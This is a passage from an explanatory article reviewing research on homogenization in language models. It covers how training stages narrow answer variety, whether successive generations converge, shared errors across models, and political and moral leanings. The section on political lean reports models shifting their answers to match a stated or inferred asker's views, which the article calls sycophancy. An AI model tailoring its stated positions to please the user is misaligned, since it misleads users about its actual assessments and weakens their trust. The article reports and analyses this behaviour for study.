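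The loss of variety was among the largest on contested topics, where the finished Think and Instruct models each kept only 22 percent of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues also had a classifier judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other, with scores above 1 meaning that contradictions outweighed agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted one another even though they had become much more alike by embedding distance. That could mean the model still expresses several positions, or that it is inconsistent. Neither measure shows which positions disappeared.

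Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning step restricts the answers. They made the Think models skip it, and concluded that variety didn't return and that the narrowing must be in the weights. This holds for most of their tasks. But on the three summarization tasks, the finished model's variety rose by 80 to 140 percent, by their own figures. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may not have been worth much.

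### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh instead measured how close each checkpoint's answers come to those of other chatbots. Each checkpoint answered all 96 prompts of the One-Word Census 20 times, and Parikh scored the answers against those of the 105 models in the main study. The table gives the average surprisal, which is lower for more conventional answers, and the share of answers that match the most common answer among the chatbots.

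| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits, 23% | 2.44 bits, 54% | 2.18 bits, 58% | 2.15 bits, 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 bits, 25% | 3.74 bits, 37% | 3.36 bits, 43% | 3.26 bits, 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 bits, 5% | 5.62 bits, 22% | 5.75 bits, 19% | 5.92 bits, 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 92 percent of the larger OLMo model's total shift toward the other chatbots' answers and 81 percent of the smaller one's. In Tülu 3, the later stages moved the answers slightly away again. The variety within each model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The larger OLMo model's effective number of answers per category fell from about nine to two and a half after supervised fine-tuning, and to just over two by the end of training.

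These figures exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning, because base models often fail to answer the question, and the stray text they produce instead counts as an unusual answer. Parikh's comparison of probabilities, described earlier, avoids this problem and shows a smaller change in the larger OLMo model.

DPO's small effect is a problem for the theory that judges' preference for typical text drives the convergence. By the formula given earlier, that preference should narrow the range of one-word answers far more than that of long ones, yet DPO raised the most common answer's share by only four to six points in OLMo and lowered it in Tülu 3. One possible reason is that DPO seldom affects one-word replies directly, since preference data consists mostly of longer answers.

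### Why DPO matters more in another study

Qiu and colleagues found a much larger effect of DPO. They compared OLMo 3 7B (the Instruct line) with Tülu 3 8B at matching stages, using 263 open-ended prompts and at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell by about a third with DPO, from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence-by-sentence matching and measures of shared wording also showed the answers becoming more similar.

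Presentation followed a different pattern. Many formatting differences between models became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, and some grew afterward. By the end of training, the models differed more in their use of headers and stock openings and closings, but less in how much they used lists.

This result is compatible with the others, partly because models can become more similar to each other without each becoming more repetitive. Suppose one model answers oak 80 percent of the time and maple 20 percent, and a second model does the reverse. Two answers from the same model match 68 percent of the time, and two from different models match 32 percent of the time. If DPO then swaps the second model's percentages, the match rate between models rises to 68 percent, although each model's answers are as varied as before.

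For embeddings, the relation between the two quantities is exact. Let D_A and D_B be the average distances between answers from the same model, and let m_A and m_B be the averages of each model's embeddings, scaled to length one. The average distance between the two models' answers is then

D_AB = (D_A + D_B)/2 + ½‖m_A − m_B‖²

The distance between models combines the variety within each model's own answers with the gap between the models' typical answers. In Qiu and colleagues' main comparison of 18 finished models, the gap accounts for only 0.075 of the average distance of 0.176.

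Two models can therefore become more alike because each becomes more repetitive, because their typical answers become more similar, or both. Some of the change at DPO was probably added repetition. In Karouzos and colleagues' figures for the same OLMo checkpoints, DPO removed 5 to 32 percent of the remaining variety on the four open-ended tasks. These losses look small in the earlier table because it gives them as a share of the base model's variety, most of which was lost before DPO.

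Qiu and colleagues also could not compare directly with the base models. They had to show the base models three sample answers to get usable replies, so they treat those results only as a reference. Their study shows that convergence continues during DPO, but it does not show that DPO matters more than the supervised fine-tuning before it. Fortier and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since similarity was already high after fine-tuning and rose further by the end of training.

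A single pair of models is also weak evidence that different companies' models converge, especially because the Allen Institute for AI did the later training of both. Its choice of preference data could have made them more alike. If two competitors each ran DPO on their own data, their models might converge less, or even diverge.

### Imitating models that were already optimized

In these open models, most of the narrowing happens during imitation. Optimization may matter more than this suggests, because the imitated answers came largely from chatbots that developers had already optimized. A student can inherit narrowing from its teacher's training, and the student's own checkpoints show only when the student changed.

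Besides the teachers' optimization, their small number could explain the narrowing. The Think line learned from just two sources, and a model that imitated only two human writers might also become repetitive. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on more models with different training, which would help in both cases. Fortier and colleagues' small experiment suggests that a base model's tendency toward certain images can surface after fine-tuning on very few chatbot-written examples. But those images were much less dominant than in finished chatbots, so something else must also contribute.

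Two comparisons would separate these causes. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers from many people and another on the same number of answers from a chatbot. They could also train one student on a teacher model's answers from before its reinforcement learning and another on its answers from afterward. If the student trained on the later answers narrowed much more, the teacher's reinforcement learning would be responsible, even though the student had only imitated.

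The results so far count against one version of the accumulated view, in which each later stage of a model's own training narrows its answers a little more. Reinforcement learning slightly widened the Think line's answers and moved Tülu 3 away from other chatbots. The results are consistent with another version, in which the effects of optimization pass from one model to the next through copied answers, but they fit a simple shortage of varied examples equally well.

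### Larger and closed models

The checkpoints in these studies come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus one Nvidia model for which Parikh tested only the base and final versions. Parikh describes any conclusion about frontier models as an analogy. Developers of frontier models rarely release base models or checkpoints, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on them.

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO on preference pairs, whereas the older complaints concerned RLHF with a reward model that scores the chatbot's new answers as it learns. This difference could affect which stage narrows the answers, so the recent studies don't refute Kirk and colleagues' result. A frontier developer may also use far more reinforcement learning than the OLMo team did. It may reward qualities such as tone and helpfulness in ordinary conversation, and a reward of that kind produced OpenAI's goblins.

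DeepSeek's models are the closest thing to a test at a larger scale. V3.2 descends from V3-0324 but gives much more varied answers. DeepSeek continued the training with a new reinforcement learning recipe, and the two models' most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Training after the base model evidently still has a large effect in big models, and it can make answers more varied as well as less. But DeepSeek changed several things at once and hasn't released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the difference can't be attributed to any one change.

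Even the same model can give different results in different settings. When Parikh ran the final Nvidia model locally in a compressed form, its average surprisal was 3.57 bits, compared with 1.90 through a commercial service. The two versions had the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories. Comparing stages within one open model is therefore much more reliable than comparing its final score with a commercial chatbot's.

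## Whether models grow more alike with each generation

Comparing checkpoints of a single model shows which training stage narrows its answers, but only comparing successive releases can show whether the narrowing builds up from one generation to the next. If the effects of optimization accumulate, each generation should repeat itself more than the one before. Different companies' models should also grow more alike, provided their rewards favor the same answers. Several teams have compared models released in different years, and their results seem to conflict.

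### Distances between companies' answers

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each prompt in two sets once, at temperature 1. One set asked for inventive uses for ten everyday objects, and the other was the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. The models came out in 27 different months, which the researchers grouped into nine periods of three. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance between different companies' answers to the same prompt.

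For inventive uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the everyday prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. The fitted trends fall by roughly 22 percent in total for inventive uses and 4 percent for everyday prompts.

Some companies released many more models than others, so the researchers also picked one model per company at random in each period and fitted the trend again. They repeated this 1,000 times. The distance fell over time in every run on both sets of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on which model represents a company. However, this procedure doesn't correct for changes in the mix of companies as new ones entered the market.

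The study used only one answer per model, so it can't show why the distance fell. By the formula given earlier, the distance would fall if every model became more repetitive, even if their typical answers stayed just as far apart.

Length could also explain part of the larger drop. Patel and colleagues computed one embedding for each model's whole list of uses. Two long lists from the same pool of ideas will usually have more similar embeddings than two short ones, because unusual ideas average out. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compared models from 2024 and 2026, found that the newer ones wrote much longer texts. Patel and colleagues did not control for length or model size, and they call their analysis preliminary.

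### More like themselves, less like one another

Qiu and colleagues tested five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one release from each family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Every model answered 279 prompts at least 30 times, so the researchers could measure how much each model repeated itself separately from how similar the models were to each other.

Within models, 22 of the 25 measures changed significantly, and 17 of those showed a model's answers to the same prompt becoming more alike. Between models, 21 measures changed significantly, but 14 of those showed the families becoming less alike. The table lists some of the changes in average distance between families.

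| What the measure compares | Change in distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole answers, by embedding | −10% |
| Answers matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | +3% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Number of paragraphs for the length | −22% |
| Answer length | +32% |
| Richness of vocabulary | +78% |
| Stock openings | +85% |
| Stock closings | +169% |

The first row is consistent with Patel and colleagues' findings, but the second suggests the opposite. Sentence-by-sentence matching pairs each sentence with the most similar one in the other answer and averages the results. This method matched people's ratings of meaning more closely than whole-answer embeddings did, so it is probably the better guide to content. Both rows can be right, since two chatbots asked about presents for a teacher might both recommend something personal, but one might suggest a mug and the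 other a plant.

The 10 percent drop in embedding distance could have happened without the families' typical answers moving closer together. At the distances found in the researchers' wider set of 18 recent models, a 10 percent drop is about 0.02, and an equal drop in the distance between each model's own answers would be enough to produce it.

The largest increases are weaker evidence than they seem. The measure for stock closings is how often one of two answers has such a closing and the other doesn't. If none of the five families used them and then one began to end every answer with an offer of further help, four of the ten pairs of families would differ, and the figure would rise from 0 to 0.4. The length measure is a difference in characters, so it grows when all answers get longer. A tally of the measures is also a rough way to weigh the evidence, because it depends on which 25 the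 researchers chose, and several of them overlap.

The models weren't perfectly matched either. Qwen's model shrank from 14 to 9 billion parameters, while Gemma's grew from 9 to 12 billion. The 2026 OLMo was trained with DPO but not reinforcement learning, because its developers had released no later checkpoint. The significance tests show that the changes hold across prompts for these 15 small models, but not that other families would change in the same way.

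### One-word answers across product lines

The One-Word Census covers many more commercial models. Parikh ordered 58 models from six developers by release and checked whether their answers became more conventional, measured as lower surprisal. Within product lines, later models tended to give more conventional answers. The correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, and one this strong would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

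| Product line | Surprisal from earlier to later releases |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.11 bits (2.5 Pro) to 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) to 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) to 1.17 (4.5), then flat |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5) to between 1.20 and 1.57 (Qwen 3 releases) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) to 1.00 (Opus 4.5), then up to 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3-0324), 3.23 (V3.2), then 1.81 and 1.89 (two V4 models) |

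The reversal among Claude models is uneven. In the fifth generation, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored between 1.67 and 1.98 bits, while Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35.

These sequences also mix large and small models. Gemini's runs from a Pro model to a Flash model, for example, so the fall could partly reflect a change of size. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the overall correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Grok, the Flash models and the larger Qwen models still became more conventional, but Claude's larger models became less so. Without Claude, the correlation would be −0.40, though Parikh warns that this exclusion was chosen after seeing the data.

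Where the answers became more conventional, the change was largest in categories with one dominant answer, such as trees. In those categories, the developers' newest models averaged 0.48 bits, compared with 1.04 for their oldest. In categories without a clear favorite, the newest averaged 2.51 and the oldest 2.90. This is roughly what one would expect if newer models chose the existing favorites even more often.

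A model's surprisal score can also fall because it stops giving alternatives to its most common answers, even if those answers stay the same. Across all 105 models, surprisal had a correlation of 0.85 with the variety of each model's own answers.

Reasoning before answering could also explain part of the trend, because it tends to make answers more conventional and the oldest chatbots in the census didn't do it.

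Most of the models in the census are recent, so newer models might score as conventional just because they resemble one another. To check this, Parikh rescored the models against equal numbers of models from each of three release periods. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.986.

### More claims, but fewer than a web search

Factual claims show the opposite trend. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as the Berlin Wall and K-pop.

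Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. Capturing a model's range takes a larger sample when its claims are more varied, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its model would produce. They then computed the effective number of different claims per topic.

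The effective number of claims generally rose with newer releases in every family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains. But every model still produced a narrower range than the top 40 pages of a Google search, which contained 3,110 effective claims per topic. GPT-5, the best model, reached 2,621, about 16 percent fewer. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the shortfall as 18.7 percent, but that is how much higher the search figure is than GPT-5's. The true gap is probably wider, because the search results were a less complete sample than the models' answers.

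Most models were much further behind. They averaged about 940 effective claims when they answered from memory and 1,600 when they also received passages from the search results.

These numbers can rise even if the kind of repetition that Qiu and colleagues measured also increases. They repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording. A newer model may vary its answers more when the wording changes and still give nearly the same answer whenever the wording is the same. Wright and colleagues also did not measure whether different models make the same claims, so two models could each double their range of claims and end up making identical ones.

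Longer answers may account for some of the gain in variety, since they have room for less obvious facts. The researchers also didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the variety could come from mistakes.

### Larger models tend to vary less

Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims, while larger models made less varied ones. After adjusting for the model version, they estimated about 1,130 effective claims for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. They suspect that larger models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. Another possibility is that small models make more mistakes, and each mistake counts as a different claim.

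The pattern extends beyond facts. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tests whether models can give several different and useful answers. Models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts. Much smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, gave the most varied answers.

If the newer models in a comparison are also larger, an effect of size could look like a decline in variety across generations. This matters most for Patel and colleagues' results, because they didn't control for size. Size can't explain the gains that Wright and colleagues found, because they compared successive versions of about the same size.

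### Grammar, vocabulary and passing fashions

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, looked for a decline in grammatical variety. They gave six older and six newer models the headline and first three words of New York Times stories and had them write the opening paragraphs. A rule-based parser labeled the grammatical constructions and word types in each sentence, and the researchers measured the variety of both using entropy.

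The newer models used a narrower range of both, while the newspaper's writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the newspaper's text and 35 to 39 percent of the older models' text, but only 1 to 4 percent of the newer models'. The newer models also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements. Gude and colleagues suggest that the models do this to avoid factual errors.

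However, the older models were all base models that continued the text, while the newer ones were tuned assistants instructed to write two or three sentences as a professional journalist. Mistral's two versions have the same number of parameters, yet the share of short sentences fell from 38 percent in the older base model to 4 percent in the newer assistant. Assistant training and the different instructions are the obvious explanations. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens after pretraining than about a trend over generations.

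The particular words that models favor seem to change between generations. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that Korean words for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" have become less common in recent abstracts, while others, such as the word for "structural", were still becoming more common in 2026. The declining words are those that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used most. A model trained in Korea and released in December 2024 used them at similar or higher rates. Two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and one from OpenAI, mostly favored the newer words.

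The models' vocabulary depended more on their year than on their developer. Only five models were tested, but if the pattern holds, companies' models pick up and drop habits at about the same time. This turnover makes more sense if developers copy from the same recent models, or if judges tire of the same words. If habits simply accumulated, the old words would keep spreading.

### Shared mistakes

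On questions with one right answer, accurate models have to agree most of the time, so researchers compare their mistakes instead. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a score that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same option if they spread their mistakes evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 25 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option another 2.8 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 9), so their expected agreement is 27.8 percent. If they actually agree on half of the questions, then κ = (0.5 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or about 0.31.

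Goel and colleagues divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This trend was stronger in tuned models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same with more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a set with mostly ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models had the same developer and, where the data allowed, for architecture and size.

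Neither team sorted models by release date. Newer models are generally more accurate, so their mistakes have probably become more alike, but that is an inference. The comparison with random guessing also exaggerates how unusual the agreement is. Some wrong options are tempting, and people choose them too. A few questions in large test sets have the wrong answer marked as correct, so two models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake.

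*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Because the same outcome is subtracted from every forecast, the errors are correlated almost automatically. Two people who answered 50 percent to every question would have a correlation of 1. The paper also compared the models at only one point in time.

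### Where the studies disagree

The table lists the main differences between the studies.

| Study | What it compares | Is size controlled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Different companies' answers to one prompt, by embedding | No | More alike, but only slightly on everyday prompts |
| Qiu and colleagues | Repeated answers from five open families, on 25 measures | Partly | More repetition within models; less similarity between them on most measures |
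| Parikh | One-word answers against those of all other models | Yes, by tier | More conventional in four of six product lines; no overall trend |
| Wright and colleagues | One model's claims across differently worded requests | Yes | More varied |
| Gude and colleagues | Grammar and word types in news paragraphs | Partly | Less varied, but older base models against newer assistants |
| Goel and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions | Partly | More alike as accuracy rises; release dates not compared |

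Few of these results directly contradict each other. The clearest conflict is over whether different companies' longer answers are converging in content. Comparing embeddings of whole answers suggests that they are, but this isn't supported by sentence-by-sentence matching, which points the other way. The evidence for convergence between companies is still weak, because the embedding trend on everyday prompts is small and could come from repetition within models. The evidence for growing repetition within models is stronger, although it comes mainly from 15 small open models.

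That combination fits one version of the accumulated view quite well. In the earlier example of two companies whose judges slightly favored different metaphors, each chatbot became more repetitive while the two grew less alike. But the finished models would look the same without inheritance if developers started each generation from a fresh base model and applied more optimization each time.

The reversals are harder to reconcile with steady accumulation. Some of Claude's fifth-generation models moved away from the most common answers, and DeepSeek's answers became more varied in V3.2 and more conventional again in V4. A single generation's training choices can evidently outweigh what the model inherited. The growing range of claims is less of a problem for the theory, because judges may reward detailed answers, and training models to give more detail would add claims. Shared mistakes are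 weak evidence for or against the theory, since models could learn the same misconceptions from the same text.

### A study that could decide

Comparing finished models isn't enough to show whether any growing similarity comes from inheritance or from heavier optimization. A decisive study would have to train several generations in two parallel lines. In the first, each new model would inherit what developers normally carry over, such as old weights, fine-tuning examples written by earlier models, and AI judges. In the second, each model would start from fresh weights and be trained with human-written examples and new human judgments. Both lines would use the same model size, number of examples and amount of optimization.

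If the first line became steadily more repetitive than the second, inheritance would be responsible. If both became more repetitive by the same amount, each generation's own training would be enough to explain it. Running the first line twice, using judges with different tastes, would also show whether accumulation makes companies' models more alike or more different.

Researchers would need dozens of answers per prompt after each training stage to track each model's repetition separately from the gap between models' typical answers. They would also need people's answers to the same prompts. The prompts should include one-word choices, ordinary requests and factual topics, because existing studies show that trends can go in different directions for different types of prompt.

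Training several generations of large models this way would be expensive, but small open models could provide a first test. For commercial chatbots, a cheaper option is to give every new release the same prompts while it is still available. Parikh's census has already lost some data because older models disappeared from the service it used. The census's measurements seem stable enough for this purpose. When Parikh repeated 31 of the prompts with 41 models after about three months, the combined answers differed from the earlier ones hardly more than two random halves of the same data differ from each other.

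## Whether opinions and values converge

Several studies report that chatbots lean the same way on political and moral questions. That finding combines three claims, which can be true separately. For example, one chatbot might oppose the death penalty every time someone asks, chatbots from competing companies might all oppose it, and their answers might differ from the public's.

### Questionnaires, forced choices and ordinary writing

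The most common method is to give a model a survey that people have already answered. Santurkar and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports that they found the leading models of the time to be closer in their answers to educated, liberal Americans than to the general public.

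Researchers often compare a model with people by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps along the answer scale that probability has to move to turn one set of answers into the other. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces an OpinionQA question about how high a priority the government should give to spending more on education. Among the people surveyed, 53.8 percent chose "a top priority", 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent gave it a lower priority and 3.9 percent opposed it. If a model always answers "a top priority", the distance is

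0.340 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 + 0.039 × 3 ≈ 0.62 steps

Dividing by the three steps between the ends of the scale gives about 0.21. The model always gives the majority's answer but represents the public poorly, because almost half of the public answered differently.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured models' values with forced choices instead of a survey. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, replying only "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility, a score chosen so that the difference between two outcomes' scores predicts how often the model picks one over the other.

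The third method is to examine what models write for ordinary users. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues with requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about". Another model then classified the stance of each text, from entirely positive to entirely negative.

### Opinions that the format creates

A forced-choice question can make a slight tendency look like a firm opinion. If a model gives one side of a dispute a probability of 55 percent and the program always picks the most likely answer, the model takes that side every time. A chatbot that would normally lay out both sides can't do so when it must answer with a single letter.

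Strict length limits have a similar effect. The Washington Post had chatbots answer political questions in at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and reported how often they gave only the left-leaning argument. The forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test with fewer restrictions.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning argument only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning argument only |
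|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No added instructions, live disputes only | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, where most Republicans would reject the answer that the test counted as conservative. The format and choice of questions thus produced most of the one-sidedness, but not all of the lean. Stricter scoring of the answers in the last row still found at least some leftward preference in 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29 percent of Claude's. AI models from the same two developers did the scoring, though the author checked samples by hand.

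Forced choices about human lives give even stranger results. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked outright. They fitted a curve to its choices, in which the utility of N lives in a country is a ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same slope a, the numbers of lives with equal utility are in the ratio

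N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

The ratio grows exponentially with the gap in b and also grows as a gets smaller. When the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a is small, so a mild preference between countries can produce an enormous exchange rate. The rate fairly summarizes the model's choices in the test, but it doesn't show that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

### Political lean across companies

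Törnberg and Schimmel gave 1,540 questions from the Pew panel to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democratic respondents than to those of Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the range was 75 to 82 percent.

They then repeated 500 of the more partisan questions, adding a sentence about who was asking. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

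| Who is asking | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Adapting to the user's apparent views is called sycophancy. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the unnamed asker, 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. The two researchers suggest that the usual test partly measures which answers models predict such a person wants. These descriptions are weak evidence for this, because a model may predict that the asker wants the answer it would give anyway. But the large shift in answers for a conservative asker is hard to explain if the models have a fixed ideology.

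The six models in the experiment were within seven percentage points of one another when no asker was stated, but they were spread over 29 points when the asker was conservative. A standard survey, which doesn't state who is asking, can therefore make the companies' models look more alike than some users would find them.

IssueBench tested eight models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o mini) in late 2024. On more than 70 percent of the issues, each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts, even though the requests didn't call for one. That stance could be neutral, as it was on 69 of the 180 issues where GPT-4o mini was consistent. This consistency fits the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found on contested topics.

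The models' stances were also very similar. Röttger and colleagues measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over the issues, the largest divergence between any two models was 0.02. Even a divergence this small can be visible. For example, two models would diverge by about 0.02 if one wrote positively about an issue 58 percent of the time and the other 42 percent, with the rest negative.

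Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues, using the voters' answers to yes-or-no questions on the website iSideWith. They subtracted the share opposed from the share in favor, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, and they were closer to Democrats on all but three issues. On ten issues, they were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models ranged from −0.51 to −0.47. The site's users are volunteers and may not represent either party well.

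In July 2026 The Economist gave 25 newer models questions from a survey of American voters, and most still leaned left when asked in English. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the results at length. Grok models, from Elon Musk's xAI, were closer to the center on economics but as liberal as the others on social issues. The only socially conservative model was DeepSeek V3.2, which also stood out for its unusual answers in the One-Word Census.

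### American values in Chinese models

The Chinese government requires developers to embed socialist values in their models. If national policy determined a model's general outlook, Chinese models' views should be closer to those of Chinese people than American models' views are. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with ten models from each country. They used 36 questions about moral values and 19 from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people per country for the moral questions and more than 2,300 per country for the others.

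The researchers turned each set of answers into a list of numbers, adjusted so that only the relative importance of the items counted, and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity score was 0.30 higher with individual Americans than with individual Chinese people. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese made little difference.

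On the moral questions, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But this difference was substantially larger for each of the 20 models, so the pattern in the human answers can't explain the whole result.

Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions about political regimes because it had no Chinese responses to them. Those are the subjects on which Chinese models differ from others. In IssueBench, the models disagreed most about internet restrictions in China and China's political system. The other models were clearly negative about the restrictions, but Qwen was often neutral, and it wrote mostly positive texts about the political system. DeepSeek likewise rejected Taiwan's independence in The Economist's test. Chinese models thus seem to answer differently on subjects that matter to the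 Chinese government, but those differences haven't spread to moral questions in general.

Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey items in English and in two written forms of Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. This is compatible with the small effect Haslett and colleagues found, because changing the language can shift all the models' answers together without bringing them much closer to the answers of people who speak it.

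The Economist also placed its 25 models on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from economic security to personal freedom. Most models were more secular and more in favor of personal freedom than even the Western countries they most resembled. However, each country's position is an average, and many people in those countries are probably as secular and as much in favor of personal freedom as the models, so the models' values may still fall within the human range.

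The models' values also differed from one another. The investor Tunguz points out that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost identical, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular scale. Coming from the same company did not give the two DeepSeek models similar values.

### Rankings of outcomes, people and countries

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. Across 23 models, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and the spread of utilities among models of similar ability was −0.98. They suspect overlapping pretraining data is the cause.

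Part of the trend could come from noise. Suppose every model has the same underlying ranking, but weaker models answer less consistently. If the shared part of the utilities has variance S and each model's random part has variance R, the expected similarity between two models is about

S / (S + R)

If the shared and random parts have equal variance, the similarity is 0.5. If the random part's variance shrinks to a ninth of the shared part's, the similarity rises to 0.9, even though no model's values have changed. Mazeika and colleagues' results make this plausible, because weaker models more often had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The list of outcomes also includes $5,000 and a ceramic coffee mug, and agreement about those is no cause for concern.

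The models in the main comparison clustered tightly on 150 proposals for American policy. But Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians in that comparison, so there was no baseline from real people.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forced-choice approach. It has models choose, for example, which of two people, companies or countries they would rather see gain influence. A statistical model then turns the choices into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Parikh summarizes the result as models ranking the world almost identically. However, the dashboard drops refusals, so if a model declines most comparisons between politicians, its ranking of them depends on the few it accepts. It also has no rankings made by people, which would show whether the agreement is unusual.

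### When a company wants a different outlook

The nonprofit CivAI asked 20 models to name their favorite person. Almost all chose Mahatma Gandhi, but the latest Grok models always chose Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*.

Grok differs on some broader subjects too. In The Economist's test, it was more traditional than nearly all countries on the secular scale. It mostly agreed that very rich people deserve their success, while ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. Grok also opposed teaching children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, which ChatGPT generally supported. But like the other models, it supported same-sex marriage and affirmative action. Grok's developer, like those of the Chinese models, seems to have changed particular opinions but not the underlying outlook that the models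 share.

Other companies aim for models that show no opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for matching written traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Claude declined to take a side on the gender identity question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test based on realistic conversations, which the company also uses in training.

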